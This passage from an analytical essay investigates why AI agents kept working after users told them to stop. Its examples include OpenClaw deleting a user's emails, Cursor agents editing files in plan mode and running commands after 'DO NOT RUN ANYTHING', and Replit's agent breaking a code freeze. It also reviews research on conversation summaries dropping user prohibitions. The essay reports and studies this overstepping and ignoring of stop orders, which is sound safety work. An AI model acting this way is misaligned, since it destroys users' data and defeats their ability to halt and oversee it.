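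This is how the successive lists treat her four messages:

| Yue's message | Six-word list | First patch | Release 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | Ordinary chat | Ordinary chat | Ordinary chat |
| "Do not do that" | Ordinary chat | Ordinary chat | Aborts the run |
| "Stop don't do anything" | Ordinary chat | Aborts the run | Aborts the run |
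| "STOP OPENCLAW" | Ordinary chat | Aborts the run | Aborts the run |

With the release installed, and assuming the abort itself worked, her run would have ended at 6:01 pm.

The queue took longer to change. The OpenClaw Newsletter of 2 May lists "active-run steering by default" among the highlights of version 2026.4.29, which was then in beta. The current edition of OpenClaw's *Command queue* confirms `steer` as the default on all channels. For users who object in their own words, this change matters more than the longer phrase list. A list can't cover every objection, but under `steer` a message like "those are the wrong emails" reaches the model during the run, when it can still prevent some of the harm. When a run cannot accept steering, however, the harness still holds the message until the run ends.

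### Missed stops and false stops

A harness that aborted whenever a message contained "stop", "wait" or "do not" would also end runs that the user wanted to continue, because people use the same words to give an agent tasks and corrections. "Stop the newsletters from reaching my inbox" and "Wait for Anna's reply before you book" are tasks. "Do not do that for the invoices" is a correction from someone who wants the agent to carry on with everything else.

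Exact matching nearly eliminates this kind of error, but it misses some real orders to stop. The release notes describe the new behaviour as "strict standalone matching", so the maintainers added phrases but still require an exact match. The results can be arbitrary. OpenClaw's current help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, lists "do not do that" but not "don't do that", which is what most people would type. It lists "stop doing anything" but not "stop deleting", "stop now" or "cancel". Typing "stop" twice in one message also fails to match.

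"Wait" was among the original six words and remained after the first patch, but the help page now lists "halt" instead. The page gives no reason for the change, but "wait" is the most likely of the six to cause a false stop, because people type it on its own when they have just remembered a detail and are about to add it in the next message.

A missed stop can do more harm than a false one. After a false stop, the user usually just has to say "carry on", although aborting halfway through moving files or updating a database can leave a mess. In Yue's situation, a missed stop means losing every email the agent gets to before she reaches the computer. This is a reason to match stop messages more loosely while an agent is running destructive commands. For instance, the harness could hold the next command whenever a short message begins with "stop" or "don't", and ask the user what they meant.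 A user who hadn't meant to stop the run would only have to answer that question.

The queue modes strike the balance in other ways. Under `interrupt`, any message aborts the run, so the harness never misses a stop order that reaches it, but a user who adds "and check the spam folder too" also aborts the run. Under `steer`, the model interprets the message. It can tell "Do not do that" from "Do not do that for the invoices" much better than a list of strings can, but the stop takes effect only at the next model boundary, and only if the model complies.

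OpenClaw now combines the two approaches. A short list of phrases triggers an abort, and the model receives everything else during the run.

### What the code leaves open

The argument is strongest on the abort list. The version of OpenClaw that Yue was running is not publicly known, but that hardly affects this part of the argument. The longer list copies phrases from her screenshot, so the maintainers must have written it after the incident, and she cannot have had it installed at the time. OpenClaw therefore handled her orders as ordinary chat, unless she had altered the code herself.

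The argument about the queue depends on Yue having used the default mode. OpenClaw lets users override the default for a single conversation, a channel or the whole installation. Yue had used the agent for weeks and works on AI safety, so she is more likely than most people to have changed a setting. Still, most users leave most defaults alone, and she has not mentioned the queue. She spoke only of compaction when she explained what went wrong.

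The patch is weak evidence that her messages never reached the model. It shows that the maintainers looked at her screenshot and thought the messages in it should have ended the run. They would have had the same reason to add the phrases if the model had read all her orders and kept deleting, since an emergency stop is useful either way. The April change to `steer` is even weaker evidence about February, because the newsletter's summary does not connect it with her case.

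A plain "stop" might not have saved Yue's inbox either, although the reply on X assumed it would. Even if the harness recognises a stop command, another command already under way may keep running. The harness must also have a run registered that it can abort. In early June 2026 the OpenClaw Newsletter listed a fix for a case in which no run was registered, so `/stop` did nothing while the harness was carrying out `/compact`, the command users type to start compaction manually. Yue's compaction started automatically, so this defect may not have affected her, but it shows that a correctly typed stop command could fail too.

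Yue's later exchange with the agent is no evidence that the model had received "STOP OPENCLAW" while it was deleting emails. She asked whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her question was about the instruction she gave before the run, which she had just restated.

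The transcript OpenClaw saved on Yue's computer, which users can open to review a conversation, could probably settle whether the model received her orders in time. If her orders appear before later deletions, the model received them and kept deleting. If the deletions continue uninterrupted and her orders appear afterwards or not at all, the harness did not deliver them in time. Yue has not published the transcript. Without it, the default setting and the unanswered question suggest that the most likely explanation for those three minutes is that her orders did not reach the model in time.

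At most, this view explains why the messages she sent after the deletions began did not stop the agent. Her instruction "don't action until I tell you to" was part of the request that started the run, so no queue held it back.

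## The view that the agent had lost the user's instruction

Yue believes that the agent lost her earlier instruction during compaction. In the post that Willison reproduces, she wrote that her real inbox was "too huge" and triggered the compaction.

Experiments have since reproduced this kind of loss, and prohibitions like hers are among the instructions that summaries most often omit. Her explanation is therefore the most likely account of how the deletions began, but it explains much less about why they continued.

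### Compaction in February 2026

According to the mid-February version of OpenClaw's *Compaction* (2026), each prompt after a compaction contained the summary and the unchanged recent messages. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) says that anything the summary leaves out "no longer reaches the LLM".

Whether the harness summarised Yue's instruction depended on how much recent text it kept intact. OpenClaw builds on the session code of Pi, a coding agent. According to Pi's *Compaction Reference*, the harness counts back from the newest message until it has about 20,000 tokens (word fragments), keeps those and summarises the rest. A request to go through an inbox is one short message followed by a long series of searches and results. Once these exceed about 20,000 tokens, the request falls into the part that the harness summarises. Pi's defaults may have been different in February, but any method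 that keeps only the newest text could lose an instruction given at the start of a long task.

Software faults could also have removed the instruction. In "safeguard" mode, an optional setting for very long histories, a failed summary could leave the model with only a placeholder. According to the notes for release 2026.2.23, which appeared the day after Yue's posts, the harness now keeps the history in that case "instead of truncating to fallback 'Summary unavailable' text" (OpenClaw, 2026). A developer's note of 8 February in OpenClaw's code repository describes another bug, in which the model sometimes received neither the summary nor the recent messages (OpenClaw, 2026).

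There is no evidence that either fault affected Yue. The second fits the evidence poorly, because one of the agent's comments exempted messages "already in my keep list", so the model's context apparently still included some of its earlier work. Her explanation doesn't require a fault, since a summary can lose an instruction even when the software works as designed.

### How a summary loses a prohibition

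Before Yue's incident, harnesses already used the obvious remedy of instructing the summarising model to keep the user's rules. *Context Compaction Research* (badlogic, 2025) collects the summary prompts of three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, and all three include an instruction to record constraints. Pi's current template has a heading for "Constraints & Preferences".

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, suggest one reason why rules disappear from summaries. A model summarising a half-finished job concentrates on the goal, the work done so far and the next step, because the next model call needs these to continue. That call can continue without knowing what the user prohibited, although it may then do the job wrongly. Other omissions are also easier to repair. If the summary leaves out the details of a file, a coding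 agent can open the file again, but a rule that the user typed into the chat may exist nowhere else.

Yue's request explicitly prohibited deletion and asked the agent only to "suggest" what to archive or delete. If compaction had removed only the prohibition, the agent would still have had a request for suggestions. So if compaction fully explains the deletions, the summary probably changed the task as well.

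In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for approval. In one session, the summary dropped the order to wait and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent then deleted ten emails. This mistake is easy to make in a short summary because a list of emails the agent suggests deleting looks much like a list of emails it still has to delete.

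In the tests, summaries of 100,000-token histories contained only about 350 to 860 tokens, hardly more than summaries of histories a tenth as long. A longer history therefore has more material to fit into about the same space.

### Why the toy inbox gave no warning

The test inbox that Wang and colleagues built held 460 emails totaling about 157,000 tokens, or roughly 340 tokens per email. Their harness compacted the conversation at 100,000 tokens, which an agent reading every message would reach after about 290 emails. Fifty emails of the same length would take up 17,000 tokens, so compaction would not run and the instruction to wait would remain in every prompt exactly as the user typed it.

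Yue's weeks with the toy inbox therefore showed that the model usually obeyed an instruction it could see, but showed little about what would happen once a summary had replaced that instruction. Her wording, "Check this inbox too", also suggests that the conversation already contained other inbox work, which would have brought it closer to the context limit.

The agent might also have passed a somewhat larger test. In one set of tool-use histories, Wang and colleagues placed a rule in the first message and used Pi's prompt to have a model summarise the conversation. The summary kept the rule 59% of the time at 50,000 tokens and 36% of the time at 100,000. To test whether an agent will respect a rule in a large inbox, the user needs a test inbox about as large, preferably one whose contents don't matter.

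### Experiments on lost rules

Wang and colleagues used their 460-email inbox to reconstruct Yue's case. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and had tools to list, read and delete emails. The request included the words "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, a scripted user wrote a phrase such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

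The hundred sessions were not independent, because the researchers ran the task up to compaction 20 times and then continued from each summary five times with different phrases. Their figures imply that 15 of the 20 summaries lacked the rule. Agents working from those summaries deleted emails in 28 of 75 sessions (37%), compared with 2 of 25 (8%) when the summary had kept the rule. Losing the rule made deletion much more likely, but the agent deleted nothing in most of the sessions without it.

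The experiment did not include agents that continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so some of the increase could come from the length of the task. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) isolated the effect of the summary more directly. One model, GLM-5.1, broke a rule in 60% of runs when the rule had been removed from its summary, and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary.

Chen's main experiment used seven models and nine tasks, such as a request to email someone outside the company despite a rule against it. With the rule in context, no model broke it. After compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for a company's own rules, but by only 6 points for acts that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Yue's instruction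 belongs with the company rules, since deleting old newsletters is an ordinary task for an email assistant and only her instruction made it wrong.

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth lacked about two, because each new summary drew on an earlier one that had already lost some of the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

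The paper also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given a total of 269 instructions before the conversation was compacted into a summary. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what the agent should leave alone.

| Experiment | Rules missing from the summary |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: the reconstructed inbox | 15 of 20 summaries |
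| Wang and colleagues: rules inserted into long histories | 83% on average |
| Wang and colleagues: 126 rules from real programming requests | At least 71% |
| Chen: one rule, with tight limits on summary length | 63 of 81 runs |
| Salle and colleagues: three rules, first compaction | About 31% |
| Salle and colleagues: real coding sessions | 19% overall; 37% of "don't touch" rules |

The higher figures come from harsher tests. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models, built many of their histories by joining separate conversations, and included two compression methods that wrote no summary and kept almost no rules. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. The real coding sessions are a better guide to ordinary use, though 44 sessions are a small sample. These rates show that losing Yue's instruction would not have been surprising, but they don't give the probability that it was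 lost, because her posts do not name the model she was using.

In Salle and colleagues' runs, the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction, so losing the rules could not have caused them to start. They suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to restate it in a summary. The same could be true of Yue's agent if its first deletion came before the compaction. Her account implies that the compaction came first, but she has published nothing that documents this. OpenClaw saves its summaries in the session transcript, which should show the order of events and whether the summary contained her instruction.

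A model can also stop following a rule that is still in its context window. Chen cites Gamage (2026), who found that models obey prohibitions less reliably as a conversation grows and attributed this to diluted attention. In Chen's own check, GLM-5.1 followed the rule in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens, but that is far shorter than a large inbox.

### Rules kept outside the conversation

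A harness can protect a rule by keeping it out of the text being summarised, usually by putting it in the system prompt, which the harness places at the start of every model call. In Pi, the model receives the system prompt first, then the summary, then the recent messages. Chen tested three models with the same rules in different places. Compaction did not raise the violation rate when the rule was in a preserved system prompt, but raised it by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry loaded into the conversation.

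A rule saved in a memory file affects what the agent does only if the harness puts the file's contents into each new prompt or the agent opens the file when the rule is needed. In February, OpenClaw could prompt the agent to save notes to disk just before compaction. Such a note might have recorded Yue's instruction, but the model would still have been working without the instruction unless later prompts included the note.

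Harnesses can also copy users' rules automatically. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, list any standing rules and add the list after the summary. This preserved over 90% of the rules. According to badlogic's survey, Codex had a simpler safeguard by December 2025 that kept up to 20,000 tokens of recent user messages alongside the summary. Those messages would almost certainly have included the original request in a conversation like Yue's, where tool results take up nearly all the space.

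OpenClaw has since added protections against losing the user's instructions. According to the current edition of OpenClaw's *Compaction*, recovery keeps a copy of the user's active request in the summary through repeated compactions. The harness also adds quotations from recent user messages, without relying on a model to choose them. New installations default to safeguard mode, which checks the quality of summaries, and the harness warns the user if a summary may have lost older details.

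These changes would probably have preserved Yue's instruction, because it was part of a one-sentence request. A rule given in a separate message days earlier is less protected. The quality checks cover the summary's structure, outstanding requests and exact identifiers, but the documentation lists no check for prohibitions. These methods only keep the rule in the model's context, and the model may still break it.

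### The messages she typed afterwards

For compaction to explain the ignored stop messages as well, a second compaction would have had to remove them within about two minutes. Under Pi's current defaults, compaction starts at about 184,000 tokens for a model with a 200,000-token context window and cuts the conversation to a little over 20,000. The conversation would then have to grow by about 160,000 tokens before the harness compacted it again, which is equivalent to more than 470 complete emails of the average length in Wang's inbox.

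The model also did not need the lost instruction to understand the new ones. "Stop don't do anything" makes sense by itself, although "Do not do that" might be unclear without the earlier conversation.

In the reconstructed inbox, the share of sessions with deletions fell from 30% to 13% when the scripted user repeated the rule in the first message the model received after compaction. Yue sent three orders, all blunter than that reminder, and saw no effect. The comparison is rough, but it fits better with the orders not having reached the model than with the model having lost only its original instruction.

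The two explanations are compatible. Compaction could have removed the instruction that kept the agent from deleting, and the message queue could then have held back the orders that might have stopped it.

### "Yes, I remember. And I violated it"

The agent's later reply to Yue seems to contradict her explanation, because if it remembered the rule, the rule was apparently not lost. According to TechBriefly, the agent also added a rule to its memory forbidding bulk email operations without explicit approval.

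The reply could be accurate in several ways. The summary might have kept the instruction, in which case it was in the model's prompt when the model deleted the emails. The agent might instead have saved the instruction in a memory file before compaction, or found it afterwards in the transcript on disk. In those last two cases, the instruction was stored on Yue's computer but could still have been missing from the prompts that led to the deletions.

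The agent could also have simply been agreeing with Yue. Yue's question restated the instruction and implied that the agent had broken it, so the model could have based its reply on the question alone. It would probably have written much the same reply whether or not it had lost the instruction, so the reply is almost no evidence either way.

The reply would have been more informative if it had included a detail of the original instruction that her question did not supply, such as its exact wording, but the quoted sentences include none. The new memory rule is slight evidence that memory had held no such rule before, since an agent trying to make amends might add one without checking.

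### The Replit freeze

Lost context could also explain why Replit's agent broke Jason Lemkin's freeze, but the evidence is weaker. Lemkin had been building the app for a week, long enough for a harness to compact a conversation many times. The freeze was a rule about what to leave alone, and summaries omitted that kind of rule most often in the coding sessions Salle and colleagues studied.

But Lemkin had repeated his order and, by his account, had put it in capitals. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, repeating or emphasizing a rule made a summary more likely to keep it, but neither made summaries keep it reliably. The order was also in `replit.md`, outside the conversation. If the harness put that file into every prompt, compaction could not have removed the order. If the agent had to open the file, the order could have been missing from its context when it ran the database command.

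After the deletion, the agent quoted the order from `replit.md`, which shows that the order was on disk and that the agent could read it once Lemkin demanded an explanation. But the agent may have opened the file only then, so the quotation doesn't settle whether it had lost the instruction by the time of the deletion.

The public record does not show how Replit loaded the file in July 2025, how full the context window was on 17 July, or whether the context was compacted before the deletion. Yue attributed her own case to compaction, but nobody involved in this one has done so. Lemkin reported the second breach seconds after posting about the freeze on X. That breach would be harder to blame on lost context if he had just repeated the order to the agent, but his post was addressed to the public, and he did not say in it when he had last given the agent that order.

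## The view that work already under way could not be interrupted

A Stop button avoids both problems described so far because it does not depend on what text the model receives. But the Cursor user who complained in June 2026 reported that files kept changing after they pressed Stop.

A Cursor staff member replied in *Cursor Agent is acting uncontrollably after prompts are stopped* that Stop ends the current turn but not a command that is already executing. "Turn" here seems to mean the whole run. With auto-run on, "an action that was already in flight can still land after you click Stop". If so, the agent has stopped, and the user is watching its last command finish.

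Other users have reproduced this with harmless commands, so the mechanism is real. It explains well how a single action could take effect after a user tried to stop the agent, but it cannot explain why an agent would start a new action after that.

### One command, a whole mailbox

An agent clearing an inbox can issue a separate tool call for each email, or it can write a short script that handles all of them. With invented command names, such a script might look like this:

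```
for id in $(list_old_mail); do
    move_to_trash "$id"
done
```

The harness treats the whole loop that moves emails to the trash as one tool call. It starts a shell and waits for it to finish. The shell does not call the model between emails, so a stop message cannot reach the model until the last email is in the trash.

In the invented five-minute run used earlier, a user who objected after 65 seconds saved 140 of 200 emails under `steer`. If a single command moves all 200 to the trash, that user saves none, because the next model boundary comes after the last email. A Stop button that only prevents further model calls saves none either. If the harness kills the process at 65 seconds, about 43 emails are in the trash and 157 are safe.

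Loops like this are common because one script is faster and cheaper than 200 tool calls, but a script also gives the user fewer chances to intervene. A comment in Yue's screenshot, "Keep looping until we clear everything old", suggests that at least one of her agent's commands was a loop.

A late commit can happen in a similar way. Committing is usually too quick for a user to press Stop partway through, but an agent can chain it to a slower step in one command. For example, `npm test && git commit -am "Fix tests"` runs the tests and commits the changes if they pass. If the tests take three minutes and the user presses Stop after one, the commit can still appear two minutes later without any further decision by the model.

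A loop can be written to check for a stop. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, which documents a Ruby kit for a standard that connects agents to tools, describes cancellation as "cooperative". The kit passes each tool a marker that shows whether the user has cancelled, and the tool's own code must check it. The example loop checks the marker before each item, but the mailbox script has no such check. The protocol's rules also allow a server to ignore a cancellation if it cannot cancel the request, and they state that a cancellation may arrive after the work is done.

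### Ending the processes

If the harness can kill the processes, it can stop a script that has no code for handling a stop request, but it has to find them all. A command typically starts a shell, the shell starts other programs, and those may start more. Killing only the shell can leave the other programs running.

In September 2025 a Cursor user showed in the thread *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled* that pressing Stop did not end a command the agent had started. The user asked the agent to run `sleep 300`, which does nothing for five minutes, and listed the machine's processes before and after pressing Stop. The `sleep` process was still running afterwards, but it now belonged to systemd, the Linux program that takes over processes whose parent has exited. The user saw the same result in a build dated a week later and complained of having to kill leftover processes by hand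 after every cancelled command. Cursor's staff said they would look into it, but no fix appears in the thread.

This is the best evidence that a command can keep running after the user presses Stop, because the test is simple and the user attached both process lists. If the command had been a deletion loop instead of `sleep 300`, it could have kept deleting for up to five minutes afterward.

At about the same time, Artemonim reported a similar problem on Windows in the thread *1.7.11*. Cursor's interface showed "Cancelled", but a PowerShell script kept running until it finished. The script was debugging a physical device, so Artemonim could follow its progress on the device's screen. Cursor's staff could not reproduce the fault and asked for more details. Artemonim returned to an older version in early October, and no fix was announced in the thread.

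Another agent platform had the same fault. According to core-be's *fix(executor): propagate Stop All signal to in-flight tool subprocesses*, the company's chief technology officer pressed "Stop All" on 20 May 2026 while an agent was running a ten-minute `sleep` command. The indicator for the running task cleared, but the command continued and blocked the agent's inbox for about ten minutes. The harness had closed its connection to the agent's output without ending the shell command. The proposed fix would also send the stop signal to commands that are already running.

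ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* (2026) describes a remedy in a framework for building agents. The framework launches each shell command in its own process session so it can end the command and its child processes together. The developers' test starts a real process, sends the interrupt and confirms that the process no longer exists. A test that checked only for the status "interrupted" would have passed in all three cases above.

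### Faults in the loop itself

Sometimes the fault is in the harness's own loop. Many harnesses handle a stop by setting a flag, a variable that the agent's code checks between steps, so code stuck inside one step never reaches the check.

Until March 2026, users of Hermes, the Nous Research agent, could not interrupt a hung agent with `/stop`. The command set a flag that the hung agent never read, so the conversation stayed locked and showed "writing..." indefinitely, as teknium1 (2026) explains in *fix(gateway): recover from hung agents*. Since the fix was merged on 26 March, `/stop` also removes the agent from the list of running agents, discards waiting messages and unlocks the conversation.

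The fix lets the user continue the conversation but does not necessarily stop the work. Hermes runs the agent in a thread, a strand of execution inside a larger program, and Python offers no safe way to kill a thread from outside. If the stuck step finishes, the agent should find the flag and stop, but until then the step can still have effects. An earlier draft also cut off every run after ten minutes, but the developers removed that limit because it would have ended legitimate long tasks.

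A user of Antigravity, Google's code editor for working with agents, could not get a new message through while a command was running. In *Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*, a thread on Google's forum from August 2026 or earlier, Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu describes typing a request to stop the previous process and getting the notice "Executor has not processed the previous input yet". The user also found no working Stop or Cancel button. A reply advises restarting the application to kill the running processes, or waiting for a 30-second timeout, but mentions no fix.

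A second Antigravity report, *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, describes the reverse of Artemonim's problem. The interface still showed the agent's tests as running after they had apparently finished, and neither "Stop Task" nor "Cancel Task" had any visible effect.

Cursor had a different fault: its harness failed to keep the agent waiting for the user. In plan mode, the agent may ask the user questions before it finalises a plan. In *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a user of a build from 8 February 2026 reported that if nobody answered in time, the agent built the plan anyway, and that it also tried to push changes to a database. No command was already running when the questions timed out, and the user had not told the agent to proceed.

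Cursor tried several times to fix this. In *Agent does not auto-continue in plan mode after answering question*, a thread about a build from 31 January, staff said the team had recently fixed a related timeout bug. They called the February report a known issue and a possible regression, and advised users to answer before the timeout. In May, a second user in Jeremy_Taylor's (2026) thread, *Cursor Agent keeps skipping questions in plan mode*, reported that the agent also continued in ordinary agent mode when a question went unanswered for a few minutes. Staff replied that they had shipped fixes to how plan-mode questions are displayed, which did not directly address that complaint.

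Cursor staff gave a clearer explanation to skizadi_yahoo, who was using a build from 25 June, in *Problem with cursor skipping the questions*. The connection could time out while a question was unanswered, and the harness then treated the question as skipped. The user had written a rule telling the agent to wait, but staff said a rule could not reliably prevent the problem because the waiting state could be lost. Their fix keeps the connection open while a question is pending and restores the question after any reconnection. It was in Cursor's nightly test version at the time, and staff expected it to reach the stable version about a week later.

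An earlier plan-mode failure may have had another cause. In *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, a user of a November 2025 build returned to find that the agent had carried out an unfinished plan and created about 50 files. The agent reported receiving a message under the user's name that began "Implement the plan as specified". The user denied writing it or clicking a button that could have sent it. The wording reads like text supplied by the software, in which case the model followed an instruction that appeared to come from the user. Staff said the team was aware of the problem and working on it, but the thread doesn't include a fix.

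### Why designers let running commands finish

One reason is that a model's request for a tool call must be followed by the result of that call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* warns that the company's interface returns an error if the user's text comes before the results. A harness therefore cannot simply insert "Stop" between a request and its result. The mid-2026 edition of OpenClaw's documentation gives this pairing as the reason for holding a message until the whole batch of calls has ended. In GitHub's Copilot agent, the harness likewise adds a user's message before the next model request, according to *steering and queueing*, which calls such messages "best-effort".

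This explains why a message has to wait, but a harness can still end the running command and record a result saying that the user interrupted it. OpenClaw now offers a "Send now" link that does this for tools that can stop safely, then passes the user's message to the model. For calls that have not started, it records the result "Skipped to process an incoming message."

The stronger reason is that stopping halfway can cause damage. OpenClaw's `!stop` command, which ends background shell commands, used to send SIGKILL, a signal that ends a program at once without letting it clean up. GitHub's *OpenClaw has incomplete Fix for CVE-2026-27486* (2026) treats this as a security flaw because a program can be "interrupted mid-write" and leave a corrupted file or database. OSV's *CVE-2026-35667* (2026) lists its severity as 6.9 out of 10. Release 2026.3.24 fixed the flaw. The safer procedure first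 sends SIGTERM, which lets the program clean up before closing, and sends SIGKILL only if the program is still running after a delay, three seconds by default.

How much harm an interruption does depends on the work. Killing a program while it rewrites a file can leave the file useless, and a half-finished change to a database may be worse than a completed one. A half-finished deletion is usually better than a finished one, since whatever the command has not reached is still there. The harness can't always distinguish these cases from the text of a command, which is a good reason for a grace period. But in the invented mailbox, the user would lose two emails in three more seconds. The risk of corruption justifies a short delay, but it doesn't justify letting the loop finish.

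### Where the explanation fits

A command that is already running when the user stops the agent can still finish. But if the harness has ended the run, it should not call the model again, so any command the model issues after the stop counts against this explanation.

This view only partly explains the June 2026 complaint. A single commit soon after the user pressed Stop fits it well, particularly if the commit was the last step of a longer command. But the user also said the agent "may start running again on its own", which this view does not explain because restarting requires a new model call.

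The case of the recreated file also fits this view poorly, because the file came back more than once, the last time after the user had archived the thread. A command that writes a file once could not have kept recreating it. A leftover background program could have, if it regenerated the file whenever it was missing. But the user described the agent starting again, and nothing in the thread points to such a program.

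Cursor's own log check also casts doubt on the staff member's explanation. If Stop had ended the two runs while a command was executing, the server would probably have recorded them as cancelled, but the logs showed that both had "completed normally". This doesn't refute the explanation, because Cursor has not said what normal completion means in its logs.

Two other Cursor threads show that a running command was not the only reason the Stop button could fail. In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, a user of a December 2025 build typed orders to stop and pressed both Stop and Cancel while the agent was troubleshooting software. A staff member noted that the agent wrote "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction." and then began checking for Python cache files, and called this "definitely a critical bug". The user said an update fixed the problem, but a later post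 reported the same behaviour in a build from 1 January 2026. In *Stopping the agent when it is paused at a terminal command*, the user who started the thread pressed Stop while a command was awaiting approval, and the agent sometimes continued even though nothing was running.

In Yue's case, one long loop could explain why mail kept disappearing after she objected, whatever the queue mode. It could not explain the several commands in her screenshot if the model issued them after she told it to stop. Willison's description doesn't establish whether it did, and the model may have requested several commands in one reply. But one of the comments refers to "ALL remaining old stuff", which sounds like a response to what an earlier command had left behind. If so, the model was called again between the two commands. Most likely, loops that were already running moved some of her mail to the trash,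 but the agent also kept issuing new commands.

The December 2025 Cursor session fits this view less well. According to *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, the agent acknowledged "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" before it ran `pkill`. The acknowledgement came from a model call, so the agent had received the order before it issued the command. At Replit, Lemkin had declared his freeze before the database command began, so obeying it did not require interrupting work already under way.

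### The label on the button

The Cursor user did not accept the staff member's explanation as an excuse. The user replied that if Stop ends only the current turn while other actions can still change files or commit code, then "the Agent is not actually under control". The user wanted the interface to make this limit "extremely clear" and wanted a reliable way to stop all activity at once, so that nobody would have to learn from an unexpected commit that something was still running.

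This is a fair demand even if Cursor cannot safely kill every command. A user who believes everything has stopped may start repairing files while the old command is still changing them. If the interface showed "Stopping: one command still running", the user would know to wait or to end the process by hand. The harness could show "Stopped" once it had confirmed the process was gone, which ConnectOnion's test checks.

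The user also called the gap in Cursor's logs a separate safety problem. Without a local record of when each command started and ended, neither Cursor nor the user can tell whether a command finished late or the agent started again.

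## The view that the model read the order and carried on

If the December 2025 incident report is accurate, Cursor's agent received the order "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", acknowledged it, and then ran a `pkill` command anyway. None of the explanations so far could account for this.

Controlled tests show that models can read an order to stop and carry on. In one experiment, two OpenAI models mentioned a halt message in every trial and never stopped. How often this happens varies greatly between models. The December case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the order that told the agent to run nothing also gave it more work to do.

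### How training could produce this

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. If the score depends only on the final state, such as whether a program passes its tests, an attempt that breaks something and then repairs it can earn full marks, while one that stops and reports the damage earns none. Such training would teach a model to treat repairing its own damage as part of the job.

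Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grader gives one point for a finished task and none for an unfinished one, and that a model repairs its mistakes 60% of the time. After a mistake, carrying on earns 0.6 points on average and stopping earns none. If the grader deducts points for ignoring a user's order to stop, the deduction has to exceed 0.6 for stopping to score higher. If the grader instead counts stopping promptly as finishing the task, stopping scores higher without any deduction. Rewarding finished work therefore doesn't make disobedience inevitable, but the developer has to include stop orders in the training tasks and score the model's responses to them properly.

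The December session looks like the product of such training, because after deleting the log directories the agent mostly tried to repair its own earlier steps. Stopping partway through would have left the job in a worse state than at the start.

OpenAI has found a similar tendency in its own models. In the system card (the safety report published with a model) for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding mainly to "overeagerness to complete the task" and to reading instructions as allowing anything the user has not clearly forbidden. The company suspects the model's greater persistence is partly responsible, and it saw stronger effects when the standing instructions emphasised persistence. Anthropic uses the word "reckless" for models that ignore commonsense or explicit safety limits while pursuing a user's goal, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a page of notes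 on its Claude Mythos Preview model.

Evidence that a model is overeager does not show that it ignores orders to stop, though. In one of OpenAI's internal examples, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking, killed active processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. It stopped as soon as the user objected.

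### Two meanings of "run"

The full order in *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* was "get everything into the correct state to run and DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The first "run" almost certainly refers to the automated tests, since running them was the system's purpose. If the second means the same, the user wanted the agent to prepare the tests without starting them.

A literal ban on every command would make the first half impossible. There is also a reading in between, on which the agent could repair files and the repository but had to leave all processes alone. The verdict on each reported action depends on the reading:

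| Reported action | Do not start the tests | Leave processes alone | Execute no commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running `pkill`, if it targeted duplicate tests | Allowed | Breach | Breach |
| Trying to start processes | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Further git operations on the first machine | Allowed | Allowed | Breach |
| Commands on the second machine | Breach of a separate order | Breach of a separate order | Breach of a separate order |

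The first reading is the most natural because it makes both halves of the order possible to follow and gives "run" the same meaning throughout. On that reading, the `pkill` command may have been legitimate, but the agent's report does not record which processes the command targeted.

The training explanation predicts the attempt to start processes. Coding agents routinely check a repair by running the program. A model that has to make tests runnable may start them to see whether they run, even though the user has just forbidden it.

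However it is interpreted, the order also gave the model a new task. An order such as "Stop. Change nothing." would better test whether the model would stop. According to the report's summary, the agent repeatedly ignored explicit instructions to stop, but the report quotes only this one. The user later swore and may have given a plainer order then, but the report records only the user's frustration.

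The wording of the agent's acknowledgement would show how it understood the order better than anything in its long analysis of root causes, but the report records only that it acknowledged the order. If the agent promised to fix the system without starting the tests, it had understood the order according to the first reading and then broken it. If it promised to run no commands at all, running `pkill` broke a promise it had just made.

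### Plan-mode rules broken while visible

Two more Cursor threads, from a build dated 19 December 2025, involve a clearer rule. In *Another PLAN-mode disaster*, the user art_m was debugging a performance problem with Claude Opus 4.5. The user switched to agent mode and asked for a minimal test change. The agent made two edits and built the program, which crashed when the user tried it. The user switched back to plan mode and sent the crash output.

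The harness now gave the model a reminder that it "MUST NOT make any edits" and that this rule "supersedes any other instructions". The agent still edited a source file and ran a build command. Neither action is read-only, so even a charitable reading of the rule would not allow them.

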